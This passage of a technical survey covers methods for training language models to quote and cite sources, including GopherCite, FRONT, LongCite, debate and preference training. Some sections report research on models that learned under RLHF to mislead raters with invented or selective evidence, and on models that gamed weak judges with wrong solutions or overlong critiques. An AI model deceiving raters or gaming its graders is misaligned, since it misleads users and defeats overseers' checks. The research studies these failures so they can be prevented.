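| GopherCite, supervised fine-tuning only, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| GopherCite, with reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

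Raters paid attention to the evidence. When Menick and colleagues paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters accepted only 3.5% of them.

Most of GopherCite's advantage came from choosing among many answers. On ELI5, the fine-tuned model's first answer did no better than prompted Gopher with matching text added afterwards, although that baseline's answers were chosen from eight attempts. Best-of-N sampling also let GopherCite choose among sources, because each candidate answer drew on a different search result in turn.

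As with WebGPT, reinforcement learning improved the first answer but helped less when the system could choose among many. On Natural Questions it lowered the best-of-64 result, although the difference is within the margin of error. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. They also used four times as many ELI5 questions as Natural Questions for reinforcement learning, which may explain why it still helped on ELI5.

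The tests were small, with margins of error of about 6 to 8 percentage points for most figures, so the gap between GopherCite's 80.0% and the human reference's 83.5% could be due to chance. The ELI5 questions were probably easier than average, because Menick and colleagues kept only those whose top Reddit answer included a link and was of moderate length. On Natural Questions, though not on ELI5, the graders came from the same pool of raters whose judgments had trained the reward model, so the test may have favoured that group's preferences.

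Raters also compared GopherCite's answers with human ones, and preferred GopherCite's 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 42.9% on ELI5. The ELI5 figure is not directly comparable with WebGPT's 69% against Reddit answers, because GopherCite's answers were compared only with Reddit answers that included links, and its evidence remained visible.

### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also use the reward model's score to decide when to abstain. It picks the highest-scoring of its candidate answers, but replies "I don't know" if that score is below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of those right.

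When GopherCite answered only the 70% of questions where its reward model scored the answer highest, the share of supported and plausible answers rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. The reward model's score worked better for choosing which questions to answer than the probability the language model assigned to the answer.

Abstaining also withholds good answers, which these percentages don't show. On the 121 ELI5 questions, GopherCite gave about 81 good answers and 40 bad ones when it answered everything. When it answered only 70% of them, it gave about 68 good answers and 17 bad ones, so it avoided 23 bad answers but withheld 13 good ones. On Natural Questions, where most answers were already good, it avoided about 15 bad answers and withheld about 20 good ones. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad answer is.

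Adjusting the threshold is easy because it requires no further training. But the threshold only filters finished answers, whereas later methods train the model to refuse when its sources don't contain the answer. Also, if raters tend to approve a certain kind of false answer, the reward model will probably score such answers highly and the system won't withhold them.

### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. People graded the same answers in two ways. In the first, raters saw each answer with its quote and judged whether the answer was supported and plausible. In the second, raters saw only the claim, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative.

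GopherCite's answers were supported and plausible 59.3% of the time, but truthful only 22.4% of the time, and both truthful and informative 22.2% of the time. So at least 36.9% of the answers were supported and plausible but false.

Learning to quote did not make the model more truthful on TruthfulQA. Prompted Gopher, which answered without quotes, was both truthful and informative 21.2% of the time, almost the same as GopherCite. Gopher was truthful more often than GopherCite (31.0% of the time), but the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Gopher avoided more questions, while GopherCite nearly always gave a direct answer.

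When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink that includes the slogan "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, but it is false. Although the quote is genuine and the page is accurate, GopherCite treated an advertising slogan as a fact about what the drink does. In another case, it answered that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

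Stricter ratings would catch some of these errors. Under the definition by Rashkin and colleagues, a statement fails if it leaves out important context, such as the fact that its source is a slogan or a novel. GopherCite's raters also had instructions to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Menick and colleagues found from comments that the raters had noticed the problem, but the instructions and examples hadn't prepared them for jokes, slogans and fiction.

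Strict ratings can't help when a source plainly states something false, as with the page WebGPT quoted on making wishes come true, because the source fully supports the answer. GopherCite's raters would have had trouble noticing this because they didn't see the page's web address and were told to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. WebGPT's raters did judge how trustworthy each source was. WebGPT was truthful and informative on 54% of TruthfulQA questions, which Nakano and colleagues credit partly to its preference for reliable sources. But the two systems used different base models and grading methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of source ratings.

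Requiring a quote can also steer a model towards a false answer. Few people have written that Red Bull doesn't make you grow wings, so a model may have nothing to quote in support of the true answer. But when asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because it could quote an article that debunks the 10 percent myth.

### Cherry-picked evidence

A quote can also be accurate and support a claim that other evidence contradicts. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. Someone who sees only the quote will probably approve the answer.

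Menick and colleagues acknowledged that requiring quotes doesn't prevent this. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training even encourages it by rewarding the model for whatever evidence raters find convincing. They expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and questions more subjective.

WebGPT often accepted the assumptions in a question. In a small experiment, it answered questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, each phrased in sceptical, neutral and affirming ways. Affirming questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often. But the wording had no clear effect on whether the model endorsed the belief, and 60 questions were too few for a firm conclusion.

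Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provided stronger evidence. They trained LLaMA-2-7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice, using rewards from a model of human judgments. Raters, who could consult the text, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. After reinforcement learning, the language model was hardly more accurate, but raters accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. A different reward model, trained on general preferences between chatbots, gave a similar rise (from 46.7% to 70.2%). The language model had learned to defend wrong answers more consistently, using invented evidence that looked more credible and selected extracts from the text.

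Constrained sampling would have stopped the invented quotes but not the selective ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, it misled raters far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. But their model argued for one of two given answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model trained like WebGPT or GopherCite would quote selectively.

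One-sided answers with citations were still common in later products. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked commercial research assistants about debated issues and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. By this measure, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8% of those from Microsoft's Copilot. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models also tend to soften disagreement when they write scientific citations. When human authors had cited a work to contrast with it, models lost the critical framing about half the time, usually by presenting the work as support. Neither study traced these habits to training on human ratings, and both habits could have other causes.

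### Debate as a possible remedy

Both teams suggested debate as a way to counter cherry-picking. Geoffrey Irving, who later worked on GopherCite, had proposed the method with two colleagues in 2018. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know less than either decides which is right.

In a debate over citations, one model would quote evidence for a claim and the other would look for evidence against it. Suppose a tourist brochure calls the Kelda Bridge the longest in the country, but an engineering survey lists a longer one. A model trained on ordinary ratings could quote the brochure and ignore the survey. Its debate opponent would quote the survey and win, so the first model would gain nothing by quoting the brochure. Debate could also handle some negative claims that no short quote can support. Menick and colleagues' example is "No US President was ever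 an AI researcher", which would be accepted if the opponent couldn't find a counterexample.

Researchers have tried debates with quotes and sources, but apparently nobody has used such debates to train a model to cite. Most experiments have tested only whether reading a debate helps a judge. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges read arguments for a correct and an incorrect answer, with supporting extracts, and had 90 seconds to look at the text itself. Adding a second round of arguments made no difference in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022).

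Later experiments added verified quotes, much like GopherCite's. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models debated a story that the judge hadn't read. A program marked each quote as verified if it matched the story word for word, and the judge was told to distrust all others. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes the same system. Carro, Mester and colleagues sum up this research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), concluding that debate helps consistently only when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. A citing model that has read many pages and shows a rater only a few lines is in a similar position to those debaters.

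*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of debate with citations. Copies of GPT-4o argued about disputed COVID-19 claims, citing reference sources they had been given. After a debate between two copies, the accuracy of human judges rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single copy's argument is much like an ordinary cited answer, in that the judge hears only one side. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an opponent protects people from selective evidence, but it doesn't show whether training with debate would produce fairer citations.

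Training at scale would probably require AI judges, whose results are less encouraging. When Carro and colleagues tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model through debate, but on mathematics. One copy of a Gemini model wrote solutions, another criticised them, and a weaker model decided whether each solution was correct. Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it.

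This worked only with a limit on the length of the criticism. Without one, the critic learned to win nearly every time by writing more, because the judge favoured long arguments. A critic of citations might likewise learn to pile up quotes that look damaging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, in coding and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers. For citations, the critic would need to find contrary evidence and recognise when there is none worth citing.

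## Extracting quotes first and answering from them

GopherCite writes its claim first and then chooses a quote. FRONT, a training method from Huang and colleagues, reverses this order. The model first copies the parts of the source passages relevant to the question, then writes its answer from them. It learns to do this through supervised fine-tuning, and later preference optimisation makes its answers follow the quotes more closely.

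### Building the training examples

Each training example needs a question, source passages, quotes and a cited answer. Huang and colleagues automated nearly all of the work of producing them. They started with 11,725 questions that people had typed into Google, of which 7,725 called for a long answer and 4,000 for a short one. Each question then went through six steps:

1. A keyword search finds 100 documents in a large collection of web pages.
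2. RankVicuna, a language model trained to order search results, picks the five most relevant.
3. ChatGPT answers the question from these five documents and cites them.
4. ChatGPT labels answers that contain too little information, and the pipeline discards them.
5. A smaller model rates how well the cited documents support each statement, and the pipeline discards poorly supported answers.
6. ChatGPT copies out the parts of the cited documents that support each statement.

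The smaller model, a LLaMA-2-7B trained on 8,834 human-labelled citations, scores each statement 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An answer stays in the dataset if its statements average at least 0.8. The two filters kept 73% of the long answers and 61% of the short ones, leaving 8,098 examples.

With a threshold of 0.8, an answer with five statements can stay in the training data even if one has no support. In the bridge answer, suppose the model rates the first two statements as fully supported and "It was the longest in the country" as partially supported. The average is 0.83, so the answer stays in the data with the exaggeration. If the model rates the last statement as unsupported, the average is 0.67 and the answer is removed. The model may also overrate support, because only 10% of the citations it was trained on had no support.

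### The output format and the loss

The model's output starts with a marker named GROUNDING, followed by the quotes, each with the number of its document. A marker named ANSWER comes next, followed by the cited answer, which may cite only documents that the model has quoted. For the bridge question, a good output would contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Quotes | (1) "The Kelda Bridge opened to traffic in June 1932"; (3) "Ada Holm designed the Kelda Bridge"; (4) "Ada Holm trained as an engineer in Oslo"; (5) "a long bridge for its time" |
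| Answer | It opened in 1932 [1]. Its designer, Ada Holm, trained in Oslo [3][4]. It was a long bridge for its time [5]. |

The model didn't quote passage 2, about the market boats, so the answer can't cite it.

The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, applied to the quotes and the answer as one long output. If $G$ stands for the quotes and $A$ for the answer, the probability of the output is

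$$P(G, A \mid q, D) = P(G \mid q, D)\; P(A \mid G, q, D),$$

so the loss for one example splits into two parts:

$$-\log P(G \mid q, D) \;-\; \log P(A \mid G, q, D).$$

The model learns to find and copy evidence by training on the quotes, and to write a cited answer from that evidence by training on the answers.

Some invented probabilities show how the two parts interact. Suppose the model quotes passage 5 in 80% of its outputs. With the words "a long bridge for its time" in front of it, it goes on to write "the longest in the country" only 10% of the time. Without the quote, it does so 40% of the time. The overall chance of the exaggeration is

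$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.16.$$

Half of these errors come from the 20% of outputs that don't quote passage 5. If the model learned to quote it every time, the chance of such an error would fall to 0.10. To reduce it further, the model would have to follow its quotes more closely.

The answer can still depend directly on the passages $D$, because they stay in the model's input, and on whatever the model learned in its original training. Quoting therefore makes some answers more likely than others but doesn't rule any out.

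### What quoting first added

Huang and colleagues compared models that quote first with models fine-tuned on the same answers without the quotes. The table shows citation F1, before the preference stage:

| Model | Method | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Prompted | 17.55 | 4.54 | 6.19 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Fine-tuned, no quotes | 65.61 | 41.15 | 21.35 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Fine-tuned, quotes first | 67.44 | 46.17 | 22.54 |
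| LLaMA-2-13B | Prompted | 17.65 | 8.46 | 5.59 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Fine-tuned, no quotes | 68.75 | 45.58 | 23.67 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Fine-tuned, quotes first | 70.52 | 50.23 | 23.85 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. For the 7B model on ASQA, fine-tuning without quotes added 48 points, and quoting first added another 1.8. The gain from quoting is small, but it appears in all six comparisons, so it probably isn't luck. It is largest on ELI5, perhaps because those passages come from the open web and contain more irrelevant text for quoting to filter out.

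The answers themselves did not become more complete. On ASQA, the share of expected facts they included went from 40.3% to 39.0% for the 7B model and from 40.9% to 41.0% for the 13B model.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model has to write the quotes itself. They had ChatGPT extract the quotes and trained a LLaMA-2-7B to answer with them in its input. On ELI5, this model cited less well than the one that wrote its own quotes, even though its quotes came from a stronger model. This may be because learning to copy evidence also teaches a model to recognise it, and a model that is given the quotes misses that training.

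### Making and filtering synthetic data

Models trained on the examples that passed FRONT's filters cited better than models trained on the larger unfiltered set. Citations also kept improving as Huang and colleagues increased the training set from 2,000 examples to 8,000.

*LongCite* (2024) introduced a larger dataset for questions about long documents, which contains no quotes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave GLM-4, a model from Zhipu AI, 50,000 documents of up to 128,000 tokens and had it write a question and an answer for each. A search program then used each sentence of the answer to find matching chunks of the document, about 40 in all. GLM-4 divided the answer into statements and cited the chunks that supported them. Finally, it read each cited chunk with its neighbours and narrowed the citation to a range of sentences, such as [6-8].

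The pipeline added citations last because GLM-4 gave worse answers when it had to cite at the same time. When GLM-4 answered and cited in one step from retrieved sentences, citation F1 was 79.1, compared with 65.8 for the pipeline. But its answers kept only 79% of the correctness score they had without citations, while the pipeline leaves the answers unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues discarded answers in which fewer than 20% of the statements had a citation, assuming that GLM-4 had written them from memory. This left 44,600 examples. The filter helped modestly. A 9-billion-parameter model trained without it had a citation F1 of 61.2 on one set of questions, compared with 63.6 with the filter, almost entirely because more of its citations were irrelevant.

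The form of the citations mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues built the dataset by retrieving single sentences, F1 on the same questions was only 50.1. They think this is because scattered citations such as [3][7][15] are harder to learn than a continuous range.

The finished dataset worked very well. Llama-3.1-8B reached a citation F1 of 72.0 after training on it, while Meta's own chat version of that model scored 19.7 when prompted and GPT-4o scored 65.6. The trained model even surpassed the pipeline that had produced its examples. (These scores are not comparable with ALCE's, because the judge gave half a point for partial support and accepted any citation that supported part of a statement.)

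Training with citations also made the answers more correct. A copy of the model trained on the same questions and answers without citations scored 67.6 for correctness, compared with 71.7 for the model trained with them. Zhipu AI's GLM-4-9B improved by a similar amount, from 65.6 to 70.4. Zhang and colleagues read answers from both versions of GLM-4-9B and found that the citing version invented less and used the whole document more evenly. They suggest that the model uses the sentence numbers it has already written to keep track of which parts it has covered. Since these models never quote before they answer, some of the benefits people expect from quoting may come just from training on good citations.

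FRONT and LongCite both need a strong model to write the examples. In *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained write its own, starting from only four cited answers. It writes many answers to each question, and a program swaps some of the citations to add variety. AlignScore, a small model that checks text against a source, then keeps the answers with high enough citation recall, citation precision and correctness. The model being trained learns from these answers and repeats the process. Most of the improvement comes in the first three rounds.

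Aly and colleagues also changed the loss so that the important words count for more:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, D, y_{<t}).$$

The weight $w_t$, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the token $y_t$ contributes to AlignScore's output for its sentence. Citation markers always have a weight of 1. In "It opened in 1932 [1]", the weight of "1932" would be high and that of "in" low. For MistralOrca-7B, an open model, citation recall on ASQA was 57.5 after training on the four examples alone. It rose to 75.8 with the filtered answers and to 84.1 when the weights were also used.

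Using the same model to filter training data and grade citations can inflate the score. In a smaller version of the experiment without the weights, filtering with AlignScore gave a citation F1 of 74.0, and filtering with a newer checker, the most accurate of those tested, gave 77.7. Filtering with TRUE gave 81.9, although TRUE was less accurate than either of them on a separate test. ALCE also uses TRUE to grade citations, so at least four of those points probably come from training the model to produce citations that TRUE accepts.

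### Where quoting first can fail

The argument for quoting first is that it narrows the text the answer draws on. Quoting reduces five 100-word passages to a few short extracts and removes most of the irrelevant text. Each extract also carries its document number, so the model can match each fact to its citation.

Narrowing can make answers less informative when the evidence is poor or incomplete. The models trained by Aly and colleagues don't quote first, but they stay close to their passages, and on ELI5 the search often returned unhelpful ones. Human raters gave their citations there an F1 of 82.7, compared with 68.7 for a model trained on the four examples alone, but rated their answers less informative, at 3.3 out of 5 compared with 4.1. Quoting first can lose further information, because a FRONT model can't cite a document that it failed to quote. This is most likely to affect statements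 that need several passages. If the model has a 90% chance of quoting passage 3 and, independently, a 90% chance of quoting passage 4, it has only an 81% chance of quoting both, which it must do to support the statement about Ada Holm's training.

Models can also invent the quotes. Huang and colleagues had people check whether the quotes from 50 outputs in each group came from the documents cited, and rate how helpful they were from 1 to 5. The trained model had been through both stages of FRONT.

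| Questions | Quotes written by | Helpfulness | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | ChatGPT | 4.08 | 93% |
| ASQA | FRONT-7B | 3.86 | 94% |
| ELI5 | FRONT-7B | 3.96 | 92% |
| QAMPARI | FRONT-7B | 3.62 | 86% |

On ASQA and ELI5, the model was about as reliable as ChatGPT, whose quotes it had learned from. The filters had checked the citations but not the quotes, so some false quotes remained in the training data. Searching for each quote in its document would have caught them.

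A model's answer may not match its quotes, even when the quotes are genuine. For example, a model can quote "a long bridge for its time" and still write "the longest in the country". Huang and colleagues saw mismatches between quotes and answers after the first stage, so they added the preference stage.

The order of the text also doesn't show that the answer depends on the quotes. In FRONT's training data, ChatGPT wrote each answer first and then looked for quotes. The trained model writes the quotes first, but it learned from quotes that ChatGPT chose to fit a finished answer. It may already be leaning towards an answer internally when it picks the quotes, in which case it is still post-rationalising.

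### Choosing evidence for each sentence

FRONT puts all the quotes in one list and leaves the model to match them to sentences later. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, instead fix the match before the model writes. The model selects extracts, groups them into one cluster for each planned sentence, and then writes the sentences in order. If $C_i$ is the cluster for sentence $s_i$, the model writes each sentence according to

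$$P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, C_i).$$

The extracts in $C_i$ automatically become the citations for $s_i$. In the bridge example, passages 3 and 4 would form one cluster and produce the sentence about Ada Holm. The input also includes the earlier sentences so that the text reads smoothly. When Slobodkin and colleagues left them out, about 30% of the sentences connected less well with the rest.

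They tested the method by prompting Google's Gemini, and compared it with a prompt in the style of Gao and colleagues that cites whole documents. People judged whether the citations supported each sentence:

| Task | Method | Sentences supported | Tokens cited per sentence | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Citing whole documents | 87.6% | 2,153 | 59 |
| Answering questions | Selecting extracts first | 94.4% | 48 | 35 |
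| Summarising | Citing whole documents | 89.3% | 844 | 47 |
| Summarising | Selecting extracts first | 79.9% | 75 | 22 |

A short extract is less likely to fully support a sentence than the whole document, which contains the extract and much more. This makes the result on questions impressive and explains part of the drop on summaries. But the model also used text outside its extracts, which was still in its input. Of the 109 sentences that people rejected, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the extract or in one next to it.

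Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a model for each step, with less success. When the task was answering questions, an automatic judge found 52.7% of the trained models' sentences supported, compared with 89.3% for prompted Gemini. The trained models had only 447 million parameters, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether training or prompting works better. Both versions run a model several times for each answer, which makes them slower, and a mistake in selecting extracts can carry through to the later steps.

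In ReClaim, a method that Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ground Every Sentence*, the model alternates between the two tasks. It writes a reference, then the part of the answer based on it, then the next reference. With $r_i$ for the references and $s_i$ for the statements, the probability of the output is

$$\prod_i P(r_i \mid r_{<i}, s_{<i}, q, D)\; P(s_i \mid r_{\le i}, s_{<i}, q, D).$$

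Here the model can choose evidence based on what it has already written. Once it has named Ada Holm as the designer, it can look for a passage about her training, which it might have overlooked if it had chosen all the quotes at the start. Xia and colleagues report that 90% of the citations are accurate.

Other methods control the wording directly. *Guidance* extracts a pool of facts from the documents and uses it to correct the text and insert citations as the model writes. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tests whether constraining generation makes quoted snippets match reference snippets more closely. With two recent open models and three sets of questions, the constraints improved the match in three of the six comparisons and worsened it in the other three.

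### Quoting while reasoning

Recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning is a natural place for quotes. In *LongR* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues told Qwen3 models that they could quote a long document word for word while reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward useful quotes. An earlier method, LongRLVR, has the model identify chunks of the document by number instead of quoting them.

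The reward for a quote depends on how much easier it is to predict with the document than without it. A frozen copy of Qwen3-4B measures this. Let $L(s)$ be the average negative log-probability that it gives to each token of the quote $s$ on its own, and $L(s \mid x, c)$ the same average when it can also see the question $x$ and the document $c$. The reward is

$$r(s) = 1 - \frac{L(s \mid x, c)}{L(s)}.$$

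Suppose the words "opened to traffic in June 1932" have an average of 3.0 on their own and 0.3 when the model can see the document. The reward is then $1 - 0.3/3.0 = 0.9$. A common phrase is easy to predict even without the document, so seeing the document helps less. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a sentence of common knowledge got a reward of 0.38, and a random code that answered the question got 0.91. The model receives the average reward over its quotes, plus 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for the right format.

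This formula rewards text for being in the document and hard to guess, which doesn't guarantee that it is relevant. Yu and colleagues tested this by planting irrelevant sentences with rare names, numbers or specific facts. The relevant sentence always scored higher, by 0.25 to 0.40 on average, but irrelevant quotes could still earn a positive reward. When the reward was the difference $L(s) - L(s \mid x, c)$, without dividing by $L(s)$, the models tended to quote long-winded or obscure text. Qwen3-8B then answered no better than it did without any reward for quotes, and the smaller Qwen3-4B only slightly better.

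The main test was LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents on which guessing gives about 25%. The results for Qwen3-8B separate permission to quote from the reward for quoting:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding answers and format | 32.8 |
| The same, with a prompt that allows quotes | 31.8 |
| The same prompt, with the reward for quotes | 36.2 |

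Allowing the model to quote didn't help by itself, but rewarding informative quotes did. The gain was largest on documents longer than 128,000 tokens, where the score rose from 29.6 to 39.1. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with different random seeds, the trained model scored between 35.8 and 37.8, so the gain isn't explained by chance in generating the answers. They didn't repeat the training in this check. The scores measure only whether the answers are correct, not whether the quotes would make good citations.

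### Newer and stronger models

The strongest models now rarely misquote. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports that, in a test on clinical questions, 100.0% of the quotes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 98.9% of those from Claude Sonnet 5 matched the source. With only a prompt, both models did better than FRONT-7B had done after training.

Smaller models still often fail to quote exactly. Three of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-4.7-Flash, each left more than 40% of their claims without an exact quote, and only 69.0% of the quotes from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched. Some of these failures have more to do with format than evidence, since Claude Haiku 4.5 often built quotes into its answer instead of attaching them to claims as the prompt required.

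Even when a model copies quotes accurately, quoting first may not improve its answers. In the LongR experiment, a prompt that allowed quotes didn't help Qwen3-8B, which suggests that a recent small model gains little from quoting unless training also rewards it. In a related experiment, Saxena and colleagues had a model reason step by step before giving a cited answer. On Gao and colleagues' benchmark, this raised the share of expected citations that the model produced from 27% to 37%, but each answer took about 17 seconds instead of 3. Neither experiment used a model as strong as Claude Opus 5, and the clinical test didn't compare answers with and without quotes. The clearest evidence that quoting first improves citations therefore still comes from LLaMA-2, a 2023 model.

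## Preference training that ties the answer to its quotes

FRONT's second training stage is meant to keep the answer consistent with its quotes. It uses DPO on pairs of answers that follow the same quotes.

### The pairs and the loss

For each question in FRONT's training data, Huang and colleagues already had a filtered answer from ChatGPT and quotes that support it. That answer becomes the chosen one. To get a rejected answer, they prompted a weaker model, such as LLaMA-2-7B, to answer the same question with citations. They then placed the same quotes in front of both answers. A pair for the bridge question could look like this:

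| Part | Chosen output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes | (1) "The Kelda Bridge opened to traffic in June 1932"; (5) "a long bridge for its time" | The same |
| Answer | It opened in 1932 [1]. It was a long bridge for its time [5]. | It opened in 1932 [1]. It was the longest in the country [5]. |

The weaker model writes its answer without seeing the quotes. Huang and colleagues assume this answer will fit the quotes less well, but they don't check each pair.

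Let $x$ be the question and passages, $g$ the quotes, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is the usual DPO loss, applied to the quotes and answer as one output:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(g, y_c) - \Delta(g, y_r)]\big).$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the change in an output's log-probability since this training began. Training starts from the first-stage model, and a frozen copy of that model is the reference.

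Huang and colleagues trained for two more passes through the data with $\beta = 0.1$. The citations gradually got worse as they raised $\beta$ towards 0.5. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its first-stage behaviour, and they think this also preserves the mismatches it learned there.

### Why this stage doesn't train the choice of quotes

As in the first stage, an output's log-probability is the sum of a part for the quotes and a part for the answer given the quotes. The change splits in the same way:

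$$\Delta(g, y) = \Delta(g) + \Delta(y \mid g).$$

The quotes are the same in both outputs, so $\Delta(g)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c \mid g) - \Delta(y_r \mid g)]\big).$$

The loss therefore depends only on how the model answers once it has the quotes, so it does not train the model to choose better quotes.

For example, suppose the model writes these quotes with probability 0.8, then gives the chosen answer with probability 0.5 and the rejected one with probability 0.1. Training changes the two answer probabilities to 0.6 and 0.02. The chosen answer is now 1.2 times as likely as before and the rejected one 0.2 times as likely, so the difference in the brackets is $\log 1.2 - \log 0.2 = \log 6 \approx 1.79$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.608. If the probability of writing the quotes had also dropped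 from 0.8 to 0.3, the loss would still be 0.608, because the drop scales the probabilities of both outputs by the same factor.

This limits what the second stage can fix. In the earlier calculation, the model quoted passage 5 in 80% of its outputs. It exaggerated 10% of the time with that quote and 40% of the time without it, or 16% overall. If the second stage cut the 10% to 2%, the overall rate would fall to

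$$0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.096.$$

Most of the remaining errors would come from outputs that never quoted passage 5. The model might become more careful in those cases too, but no pair trains it to add the missing quote.

The cancellation also means that the reference model doesn't constrain the quotes. The same weights produce both quotes and answers, so training the answers could make the quotes better or worse. Huang and colleagues had people check the quotes only after both stages, so their results don't show whether this happened.

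### What the second stage added

The table shows FRONT's scores before and after the second stage. Correctness is the share of expected facts or list items in the answer.

| Model | Measure | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Citation F1 | 67.44 → 73.59 | 46.17 → 56.92 | 22.54 → 24.79 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Correctness | 38.99 → 40.84 | 10.04 → 9.18 | 12.18 → 11.50 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Citation F1 | 70.52 → 75.97 | 50.23 → 59.75 | 23.85 → 25.12 |
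| LLaMA-2-13B | Correctness | 40.99 → 41.51 | 10.06 → 9.32 | 13.94 → 11.94 |

Preference training improved citations in all six comparisons. For the 7B model, the gains were about two to three times as large as those from quoting first. On ASQA, for instance, quoting first added 1.8 points and preference training added another 6.2.

Answer correctness didn't improve in the same way. It rose slightly on ASQA but fell on ELI5 and QAMPARI. One possible reason for the drops is that the model's answers were shorter. The finished 7B model wrote 74 words per answer on ELI5, compared with 80 for the model fine-tuned without quotes. On QAMPARI it listed about three items per answer, although full recall credit requires five. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a later comparison, where FRONT cited well on ELI5 but gave worse answers than Blueprint, another trained system.

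Huang and colleagues also used QAFactEval, an automatic test of whether a text agrees with its sources. On ELI5, the answers scored higher after the second stage. But the test compared the answers with the documents, not the quotes, so it didn't directly measure the mismatch that the stage was meant to fix.

### What the comparison leaves open

To show that preference training works by tying answers to quotes, Huang and colleagues would have needed four models. Neither their main results nor their appendices include the fourth. For the 7B model on ASQA, the citation F1 scores are:

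| | No preference training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| No quotes | 65.61 | Not tested |
| Quotes first | 67.44 | 73.59 |

The published results don't show whether the gain from preference training depends on having quotes to follow. If the missing model scored about 72, preference training would help just as much without quotes, but if it scored about 66, the gain would depend on them.

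The rejected answers are also worse in several ways. On ASQA, a prompted LLaMA-2-7B includes 24% of the expected facts, compared with 40% for ChatGPT, and cites far less accurately. The training pairs probably differ in similar ways. A model could learn to prefer the chosen answers because they are more complete, better written or better cited, without learning to compare an answer with its quotes. The pair in the bridge example is cleaner than most real pairs would be, because its two answers differ in only one claim.

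Another possible explanation is the extra training. The second stage trains the model on the good answers for two more passes, and Huang and colleagues didn't test a model given two more passes of supervised fine-tuning instead.

### Pairs that differ in their citations

In *A3* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues used preference training without any quotes. They had GPT-4 read either one Wikipedia passage or several related ones and write a question with a cited answer. They kept answers whose citation F1 was at least 0.9 according to TRUE, which left 13,225 of 31,823. They then added random passages to each example so that the model would learn to ignore irrelevant text.

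These examples served for supervised fine-tuning, and their answers became the chosen answers for DPO. Wang and colleagues made the rejected answers in four ways. Suppose the chosen answer is "Its designer, Ada Holm, trained in Oslo [3][4]":

| Change | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
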